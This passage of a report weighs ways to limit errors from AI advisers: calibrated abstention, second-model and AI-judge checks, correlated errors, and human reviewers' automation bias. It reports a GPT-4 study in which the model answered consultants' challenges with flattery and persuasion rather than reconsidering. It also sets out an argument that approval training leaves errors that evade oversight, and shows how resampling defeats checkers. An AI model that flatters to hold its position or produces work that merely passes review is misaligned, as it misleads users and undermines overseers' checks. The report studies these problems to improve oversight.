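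The rule works only if the confidence score is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are right. Subramani and colleagues show that a calibrated score can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, a score that gives every answer 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to decide which answers to withhold. A score that gives every right answer 75% and every wrong one 25% is badly calibrated, yet it separates them perfectly. A user who demanded 90% confidence would reject all the right answers, but one who used graded examples to set the limit at 50% would make no mistakes.

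### Setting the threshold from graded answers

It is therefore safer to choose the threshold from graded answers than to take the score at face value. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give a procedure that works with any confidence score:

1. Choose a score, a target error rate and a short list of thresholds to try.
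2. Have the adviser answer a calibration set, a sample of questions like those it will face, and grade each answer as right or wrong.
3. For each threshold, count the answers that pass and the errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Keep the threshold with the highest coverage whose bound is within the target.

The third step accounts for the possibility that the sample has unusually few errors by chance. In the table, 16 of the 800 most confident answers (2%) are wrong. If the true error rate were 3.5%, a sample of this size would have 16 or fewer errors only 1% of the time. This makes 3.5% the upper bound at 99% confidence, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. Hoeffding's simpler formula adds √(ln(100)/(2 × 800)) to the observed 2% and gives a much looser bound of 7.4%.

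Each bound in the table has a 1% chance of being too low. There are five thresholds, so the chance that at least one bound is too low is at most 5%. Without this correction, trying many thresholds would make it more likely that one looks good by luck, just as testing many models does.

If the firm wants A to be wrong on no more than 3% of the questions it answers, the 800-answer threshold fails, even though its observed error rate is 2%. The firm has to use the 700-answer threshold and refer 300 questions. It would need about 1,900 graded answers, nearly twice as many, to certify the 3% target with A answering 80% of questions, if the observed error rate stayed at 2%. With a target of 2%, every row of the table fails, and the procedure would report that the target cannot be met.

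### What the guarantee leaves out

The firm can now be 95% confident that A's average error rate above the threshold is at most 3%. Because this is an average, some answers may be less than 97% likely to be right. Of the 700 answers that pass, the 100 least confident include 4 errors, a rate of 4%, but the more confident answers have a lower error rate, which brings the average down.

The average can also hide a group of questions on which the adviser does badly. Suppose 70 of the 700 answers concern foreign tax and contain 7 of the 9 errors. A client with a foreign tax question then faces an error rate of 10%, compared with about 0.3% for everyone else. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested moderate changes in the mix of questions after calibration. With a single threshold, the error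 rate exceeded the limit for at least one group in 47% of their trials.

Their remedy is to set a threshold for each group in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then each subject, then the easy and hard questions within a subject. Every group has to pass the calibration test with its own graded answers, and they divide the permitted chance of a mistaken bound among the groups. For each new question, the system first checks the confidence against the narrowest group's threshold. If the confidence is too low, or that group has no threshold, the system moves to the next broader group. It declines to answer if the confidence doesn't meet any group's threshold.

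On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, this method kept two of the three models within the limit in all 500 trials, but their coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro test, one of the two declined every question, and the other still exceeded the limit for at least one group.

Small groups are the main obstacle. To certify an error rate below 3% with 99% confidence, a group needs at least 152 answers above the threshold, all correct. If cross-border mergers again make up 2% of the firm's questions, a random calibration set would need about 7,600 questions to include 152 about mergers, so the firm should collect merger questions on purpose.

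The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, because Dong and Shinnou's proof assumes that future questions resemble the calibration set and that the model and its settings stay the same. After a new tax law or a new version of the adviser, the firm has to grade a new set of answers.

### Where the confidence score comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a probability. If the vendor reveals these probabilities, users can multiply them to get a confidence score with almost no extra computation. Long answers get low scores, since ten tokens with a probability of 95% each multiply to 60%, so some users average over the tokens instead. Subramani and colleagues warn that raw token probabilities are poorly calibrated and often overconfident.

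Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning, so that "$5,000" and "five thousand dollars" count as agreement. Five answers cost five times as much as one, but this hardly matters given the stakes in the running case.

Self-verification takes less computation. The user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of "True" as the score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared this score with two based on token probabilities, using five small open models and two multiple-choice tests, one of which, TruthfulQA, covers common misconceptions. The table gives the error rates of one model, Qwen-7B, when it answered only the questions with the highest scores.

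| Confidence score | ARC-Challenge, 80% coverage | ARC-Challenge, 50% coverage | TruthfulQA, 80% coverage | TruthfulQA, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 36.9% | 36.2% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| Combined token probability | 23.5% | 14.8% | 37.5% | 25.7% |
| Self-verification | 27.1% | 12.1% | 39.5% | 35.1% |

A common measure of a confidence score is the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ARC-Challenge, this was 0.555 for the average token probability and 0.886 for self-verification. The gap was smaller on TruthfulQA, at 0.593 and 0.667, and the combined probability, which needs no second question, reached 0.742. Part of the combined probability's advantage in error rates may come from better answers, because it was also used to choose the model's answers.

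Self-verification made things worse for some models. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama-1.1B scored 0.363, so it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Rewording the verification question lowered another small model's score from 0.620 to 0.548. Phalod suggests that a model may detect its own shaky reasoning but not its false beliefs, though the two tests differ in too many ways to prove this. Much larger models may behave differently, so a firm should test any confidence score on its own adviser.

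People with access to a model's internals can also train a small program to predict from its internal activity whether an answer is right. Subramani and colleagues tried this on six models and scored the usefulness of the resulting decisions from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (perfect). For high-stakes decisions on exam questions, the raw token probabilities scored 0.54 and the best version of the new method scored 0.80. But rescaling the raw probabilities to fit graded answers scored up to 0.74, so most of the gain did not require access to the model's internals.

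### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train the model to decline. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide before answering whether to solve a question or delegate it to a stronger system. They scored the decisions with F1, which is 1 if every decision is right. On mathematics, the Qwen3-4B model scored 0.51 before training, when it attempted many problems it could not solve, and 0.80 afterwards. Basing the decision on agreement among five answers scored 0.78, on the lowest token probability in one answer 0.76, and on semantic entropy 0.75.

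The trained model needed only about 150 tokens to decide whether to answer, while the other methods had to write at least one full answer. But Yang and colleagues counted a mathematics problem as solvable if any of five attempts succeeded, and a firm that acts on the first answer needs a stricter standard.

The training can also damage the model. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the bare labels "solve" and "delegate", it kept only 13% of its mathematical ability. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions left the ability intact. Another version of the model attempted almost exactly as many problems as it could solve (82.4% versus 81.8%), but 21% of its decisions were wrong because it often attempted the wrong ones.

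Zhang and colleagues asked whether trained models are better at declining. One of the training methods they tested, TruthRL, rewards a right answer with +1, a wrong one with −1 and a refusal with 0. They compared it with an untrained model whose answers were filtered by an outside threshold, set so that both declined equally often. With token probabilities as the score, 59% of the answers the threshold withheld were wrong. With semantic entropy, the figure was 85%, about the same as TruthRL's 84%. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall, because the training had also improved its answers.

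The researchers therefore trained a model only for accuracy, then used a threshold on a score based on its internal activity to decide when it should decline. At equal coverage, its error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other trained models. The advantage over TruthRL is small, and the new method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. But a user can adjust the threshold when the stakes change, without retraining the model. TruthRL's coverage hardly changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for declining.

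### How often leading models guess

Models already on sale differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. "Guessing rate" is a better name, because it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined, not how many of its answers are wrong.

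In October 2026, the guessing rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a higher rate of 59% in November for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model answered more questions correctly. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%.

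Which adviser ranks first depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The next table shows scores with a penalty of either one or ten points for each wrong answer and none for declining. The shares of wrong answers come from the published scores and are rounded, as is the share of right answers for Opus 5.5.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong | Right minus 10 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
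| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | −152 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | −105 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4% | 54 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 28 |

Fable 5.1 ranks first if wrong answers carry no penalty, Carbon if each wrong answer cancels one right answer, and Argon if each cancels more than about five. A model that declined every question would score zero. When each wrong answer cancels ten right ones, both Claude models score below zero, which is worse than having no adviser.

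In the running case, a wrong answer loses 24 times as much as a right one saves. Argon would score about zero, because roughly 4% of the answers it gave were wrong, which is the limit Chow's rule sets. However, Artificial Analysis (2026) deliberately made these questions hard by removing the ones that most models had learned to answer, so error rates on a firm's routine questions should be lower.

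The table also compares the models at different levels of coverage. Fable 5.1 answered about 90% of the questions, rightly or wrongly, and Argon answered about half. With a good confidence score and a strict threshold, Fable 5.1 might make as few errors as Argon on the same number of answers. A buyer who can set a threshold should therefore compare whole risk–coverage curves, because the guessing rate reflects only how the developer set up the model.

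### Referring 200 questions to an expert

Suppose the expert in the running case has time for 200 questions a year. Adviser A answers the 800 questions it is most confident about and refers the rest to the expert.

| Source of cost | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| A's errors | 2% of 800 = 16 errors | $3.2m |
| Expert's fees | 200 × $2,000 | $0.4m |
| Expert's errors | 3% of 200 = 6 errors | $1.2m |
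| Total | | $4.8m |

This is less than half the $10.0m cost of using A alone. Most of the saving comes from using the confidence score to choose which questions to refer. If the firm referred 200 questions at random, A would still make 40 errors on the rest and the total cost would be $9.6m.

If the expert used for referrals also replaced the 130 answers rejected in checking, at the same fee and with the same error rate, checking all of A's answers would cost $4.54m in total and would still be cheaper than referral. The earlier total of $3.63m for checking assumed that every replacement was right and cost $1,000. Leaving out the expert's errors would lower the total for referral to $3.6m, slightly below that figure.

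The expert may also be wrong more than 3% of the time, because the referred questions tend to be hard. Each extra percentage point of errors adds $0.4m a year. A would have been wrong on 34 of the 200 questions, or 17%, and the fee equals the cost of one percentage point of errors, so referral saves money as long as the expert is wrong on less than 16% of them.

### Confident errors

A was confident in the 16 wrong answers that remain. A stricter threshold would remove some of them, but each further increase would have less effect. Referring another 200 questions would cut the errors from 16 to 5. If those 5 were spread evenly among the 600 most confident answers, the firm would still expect one $200,000 error a year even if A answered only 120 questions a year.

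Such errors arise when a model has learned something false. If a filing deadline changed after a model's training, the model may give the old date with a high probability on every token, repeat it each time someone asks, and confirm it when asked to verify it. All of these scores would be high. The calibration procedure can count such errors in its sample, but it can't tell them apart from right answers. It also treats ruinous errors the same as trivial ones. To catch the wrong deadline, someone has to compare the answer with a source outside the model, such as the current text of the law.

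## Checking each answer with tools and other models

The more a check shares with the adviser, such as training data or sources, the more of the adviser's errors it will miss.

### Which checks suit which advice

The table lists five kinds of check, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Check | How it works | Advice it suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A program such as Lean confirms that each step follows from earlier ones | Mathematics, some properties of software | A proof of the wrong statement |
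| Recomputation | A program repeats the calculation or runs the code on test cases | Tax sums, loan schedules, code | Correct sums on wrong inputs, untested cases |
| Source lookup | A person or program compares a claim with the cited document | Statutes, company accounts, drug doses | A true quotation that doesn't answer the question |
| Second model's answer | Another model answers without seeing the first answer | Questions with short answers | Errors that both models make |
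| Model as judge | Another model reads the answer and rates it | Almost any advice | Errors that read well |

Repeating the calculations behind financial advice may catch few of its errors. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 190 wrong answers from AI financial agents by cause. Only two were errors of arithmetic or sign, while 145 came from missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and 32 from a wrong definition, formula or interpretation. Nobody checked this sorting by hand, but the gap is too large for a few misclassified cases to change the conclusion. One agent reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. It had used the wrong table, so repeating its calculation would have given the same wrong answer.

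Guan and colleagues built a system that checks the source, period, unit and formula behind each figure, and abstains if it lacks the evidence. On questions about figures that companies file with the SEC in machine-readable form, it accepted one wrong answer in 596 decisions. A language model acting as judge decided correctly 58% of the time. On more complex financial questions, 46.8% of all answers were right, compared with 56.4% of those the judge accepted and 76.7% of those the new system accepted.

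Advice on whether to enter a market or operate on a patient can usually be checked only in the last two ways listed in the table. No document or calculation contains the answer, and the outcome is known late, depends partly on luck and doesn't show what would have happened under the alternative. Experts may also disagree about what a good answer is. Some parts of such advice can be checked more strongly, but the conclusion can be wrong even if all the facts are right. For example, a doctor can look up the dose and the trial that a model cites, and a company can verify the sales figures behind a plan.

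### What a second check adds

In the running case, the check cuts the error rate among accepted answers from 5% to about 1.7%. Suppose the firm puts the 870 accepted answers through a second check, which also costs $500, catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its value depends on whether the two checks miss the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept a wrong answer. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of wrong answers, it is

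m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1−m₁) · m₂(1−m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. With both shares at 30%, this comes to 0.09 + 0.21ρ. The next table applies the same correlation to false alarms.

| Second check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Error rate among accepted answers | Yearly saving from second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 855 | 1.7% | none |
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 4.5 | 770 | 0.6% | $1.57m |
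| Partly correlated (ρ = 0.4) | 8.7 | 804 | 1.1% | $0.77m |
| Same blind spots (ρ = 1) | 15 | 855 | 1.7% | −$0.44m |

The second check pays for itself as long as the correlation is below about 0.78. If both checks miss the same errors, the firm spends $435,000 a year on the second one and catches no additional errors.

A cheaper option is to ask adviser B the same questions, without showing it A's answers, and refer a question to the specialist whenever the two disagree. In the firm's test, B was right on 25 of the 50 questions that A got wrong, so the comparison would catch those 25 errors. Both were wrong on the other 25, where the comparison catches A's error only if B gave a different wrong answer. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, 15 errors go unnoticed. The comparison then catches 35 of A's 50 errors, or 70%, the same share as the $500 check, and raises 15 false alarms instead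 of 95.

The yearly total is about $3.05m, compared with $3.63m for the $500 check and $8.0m for switching to B. Even if the two advisers always gave the same wrong answer, the total would be only about $5.0m. B is therefore worth more as a check on A than as a replacement for it. But using B as a check works only when it is easy to tell whether two answers agree, as with an amount or a yes or no. It is harder to tell with two long memos on a merger, which will differ in many ways that don't matter.

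### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

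Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models improve. All nine models they tested as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher (51% to 41%) on a multiple-choice version of the test.

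More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The firm's test results imply almost the same correlation, 0.54, between A's and B's errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%.

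A standard formula converts the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost every time. Correlations between pairs can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that, on open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations predicted.

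Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues found that using different model families lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, that share rose slightly. However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model across 62 tasks. Because some pairs differ more than others, a firm should measure the overlap on its own questions.

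Pairing a leading model with a much weaker one also reduces the overlap. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between leading and small open models. But in their main test, a mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, because the small models made many more mistakes. On a second, harder test, the mixed panel did better.

Giving the checker different evidence may matter more than changing the model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers deciding by majority vote whether to approve an action when their shared evidence contained a fault. Changing the reviewers' models left the share of unsafe approvals near 97%, while separating their sources cut it to 6.7%. The simulation included the shared fault by design, so it illustrates how such faults can lead to unsafe approvals but can't show how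 common they are. If a filing deadline has changed, a second model that reads the current law is a better check than one that also answers from memory.

### Why retrying can defeat a check

A model can answer the same question many times at little cost, so a firm might keep asking until an answer passes. Suppose A always gets a question wrong, but in varying ways, and the check has a 70% chance of catching each wrong answer. A single wrong answer passes 30% of the time. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Repeated asking therefore makes the check almost useless on questions A always gets wrong, which are the ones where the firm needs it most. This is why rejected answers in the running case go to a specialist and not back to A.

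Drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest score has a similar effect. Suppose half the answers to a question are right, but one in 200 is a wrong answer that the checker scores higher than any right one. A hundred draws will include at least one of these wrong answers 39% of the time, and the checker will choose it. The more answers are drawn, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one is an error the checker can't detect.

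Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first set out this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They ran more thorough tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Programs from weaker models were more likely to fail the thorough tests. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however often they retried. When the researchers penalized each faulty program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten. With a high enough penalty it could be zero, meaning a user would do better without the model. The limit doesn't apply to proof checkers, because they never accept a wrong proof, so extra attempts only help.

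Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let b be the chance that an answer passes the check, and a the chance that it is right and passes. If the user picks at random among the answers that pass, the chance of ending up with a right answer after N attempts is

(a/b) × (1 − (1 − b)ᴺ).

This can never exceed a/b, the share of passing answers that are right. On a question that A gets right 10% of the time, 9% of A's answers are right and pass the firm's check, while 27% are wrong and pass, so a/b is only 25%. On a question that A gets right 99% of the time, a/b is 99.7%. Hard questions need the most attempts, so an answer that passes only after many failures deserves less trust. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked such answers and confirmed this.

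Even with a fairly accurate checker, much of the benefit of generating several answers and choosing one can be lost. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered each of 512 school mathematics questions 32 times. Using a perfect checker to select an answer gave 77% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 53% when 10% of the checker's verdicts were reversed, and to 29% when 30% were reversed. Picking an answer at random gave 21%.

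Combining several checkers can help if their errors differ enough. Iyengar compared one judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts from eight judges. On the science questions in GPQA, the extra verdicts added 1.2 to 4.8 points of accuracy. On mathematics problems they added almost nothing, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for combined checkers. Its system, Weaver, discards poor checkers and weights the others by estimated accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tests when Weaver chose among its answers. That was about the same as o3-mini, a much stronger model at the time. A plain average of the checkers' scores did far worse. Iyengar used Weaver's published scores to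 pick answers, which beat ordinary judges on mathematics by 5 to 12 points but did worse than a single judge on GPQA.

The checker also needs to be better than the model it checks. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that answered each mathematics or science problem four times. When the answers differed, a stronger model examined them, which raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.9 points over a majority vote. When the small models examined their own answers instead, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points.

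### How accurate judges are on single answers

AI judges often do well when they have an expert's marking sheet. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and three attorneys marked 341 points in AI answers to legal research questions. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on 87.4% of the points, while the attorneys' agreement with one another was 83.4%. These results imply that GPT-5.4 caught about 83% of the failures and rejected about 10% of the points it should have passed, which is slightly better than the check in the running case.

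But each question, with its model answer and marking sheet, took about four attorney-hours to prepare. A firm with a new question has no marking sheet, and writing one would cost more than the $500 check. Judges can be much worse without a marking sheet. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), using one raised the correlation between a judge's scores and those of finance experts from 0.20 to 0.62, though the judge still overrated the AI systems' work.

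In medicine, judges have been both too lenient and too strict. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated 69.3% of 88 conversations as strong, but medically trained reviewers gave that rating to only 47.7%. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the judge flagged 44% of 120 answers as unsafe, whereas most clinicians objected to only 6.7%. It caught every unsafe answer but also rejected about 40% of the safe ones. In the running case, such a judge would reject about 430 answers a year, roughly twice as many as the specialist can replace.

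*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) and *Fin-RATE* (2026) both found that models judging financial answers agree with people about 90% of the time. However, a judge that accepted everything adviser A wrote would be right 95% of the time and catch no errors. *Damage Predicts Recovery* also found that two judges with almost the same agreement rate made different mistakes. DeepSeek tended to reject answers that a human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that a human rejected. The stricter judge is usually better when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. Buyers should ask for the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately.

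Agreement among judges is also weak evidence that they are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges agreed with one another more than three human annotators did, but their scores correlated with the annotators' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. *AI Consilium* cites a medical study in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and pooling the judges helped little. By contrast, *GPBam* (2026) cites a study of German law exams in which three pooled judges agreed with experts more closely than the best single judge did, provided they had the full marking instructions.

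### Whether AI errors are harder to catch than human ones

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that AI errors may be harder to catch than human ones. They write about AI systems that do alignment research, which aims to make AI act as its developers intend. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may reasonably disagree about the answer. Their argument covers fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and it doesn't assume that the AI is trying to deceive anyone.

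They give four main reasons. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Models also make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to another model that it is being tested, a mistake a human researcher is unlikely to make. Because AI systems share weights, data and training methods, ten papers they write may look like independent evidence but all depend on one false assumption. Advanced systems may also use arguments that people can't follow. Like Carlsmith, they warn that an error in the case for a powerful AI's safety may leave no chance to correct it.

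A proof checker removes most of these problems. It rejects unfamiliar mistakes as readily as common ones, persuasive writing doesn't affect it, and nobody has to follow the argument to know that the proof is valid. People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove. Checks against filed accounts are nearly as reliable, with only one wrong answer in Guan and colleagues' 596 decisions.

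Software tests are less complete, and here the evidence supports Bowkis and colleagues' concern. Iyengar measured how often a benchmark's ordinary tests accepted wrong programs from 17 models. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models make fewer errors, but each error is more likely to pass the tests. Training for approval could explain this, but a strong model could also fail only in unusual cases that the tests leave out.

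The catch rate can change which adviser is the better choice. If the firm's check caught only 60% of B's errors instead of 70%, 16 would get through each year, compared with 15 from A, even though B makes fewer errors. Iyengar also found that most of the scoring programs accepted wrong answers from stronger models more often, but the difference disappeared once the pass mark was reset for each model. A firm that changes its adviser should therefore measure its check's catch rate again.

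*BenGER* (2026) tests reasoning about German law, where answers are less clear-cut. GPT-5.4-mini passed a test of whether it could stand in for a human expert when grading solutions written by people, but failed it when grading solutions written by AI. On whether the legal result was correct, its grades had a correlation of 0.76 with human grades for the human solutions and 0.62 for the AI ones. This fits the argument that AI errors are harder to spot, but the grader that did worse on them was itself an AI.

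Kohli's results are consistent with the claim about shared training. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, while the human annotators on the same questions were equivalent to 5.8. However, the comparison favours the humans because the study treated the annotators' majority view as the right answer.

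## People as the check on each answer

The running case assumes a 70% catch rate, which may be too high when the check is a person reading the answer. If the reader caught fewer than about 26% of adviser A's errors, the firm would save more by switching to adviser B and checking nothing. In recent experiments, people caught from about 20% to 60% of errors.

### How many wrong answers people catch

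*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Most participants could ask a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, for help with a puzzle and could ignore its answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short justification each time. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time and rejected it about 27% of the time, which is the catch rate. They rejected it and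 found the right answer in 19.7% of these cases, and rejected it but gave a different wrong answer in 7.1%.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when its answers were right and 31.5% when they were wrong. They were also 11.7 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the second experiment, people followed wrong advice about as often with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle (72.3%) as without one (74.6%).

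These puzzles are meant to mislead, and the participants had little to lose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which errors in AI advice also lowered the performance of professionals working in their own field. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

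If the whole drop in correct first-choice diagnoses came from the three cases with bad advice, the physicians still got about 62% of those cases right. Some of those correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never looked at the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists did worse. Twenty-seven of them rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

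*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. *One note in three* (2026) cites a software vendor's finding that clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The vendor has an interest in that comparison, but it also suggests that clinicians miss many errors in AI-written text.

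| Reviewers | What they reviewed | Wrong advice they overcame |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Mammogram ratings | 20% |
| Physicians | Draft messages to patients | about 25–33% |
| Paid volunteers | Reasoning puzzles | 27% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Mammogram ratings | 46% |
| Physicians trained in using AI | Written cases | about 62% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because some count rejected answers and others count right final answers. With a catch rate of 27%, using A with checks would cost the firm about $7.9m a year in total, barely less than the $8.0m for using B without checks. With a catch rate of 62%, the total would be about $4.4m.

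### Arguing with the adviser

Many people check an answer by asking the model to defend it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more supporting statistics. If they pressed further, the replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further challenges brought a wider mix of arguments and appeals to credibility.

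Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. A model that defends a reasonable recommendation when asked is working as intended. But Lijo cites a related experiment at BCG whose designers deliberately picked a task the model handled badly. Consultants who used the model finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

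More reasoning from the same model may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians diagnosed better with a model's suggestions. Biased suggestions took away much of that gain, and further analysis by the model did not restore it. The BCG researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat.

### Why reviewers miss errors

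Checking takes effort, and reviewers who skip it usually face no consequences. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, cites an analysis of more than 100 studies which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort in many kinds of tasks. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 people to tell food facts from myths. Those who habitually leave decisions to others relied more on the AI's suggestions and spent less time reading its explanations. People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, so they may be least likely to check the answers that most need it.

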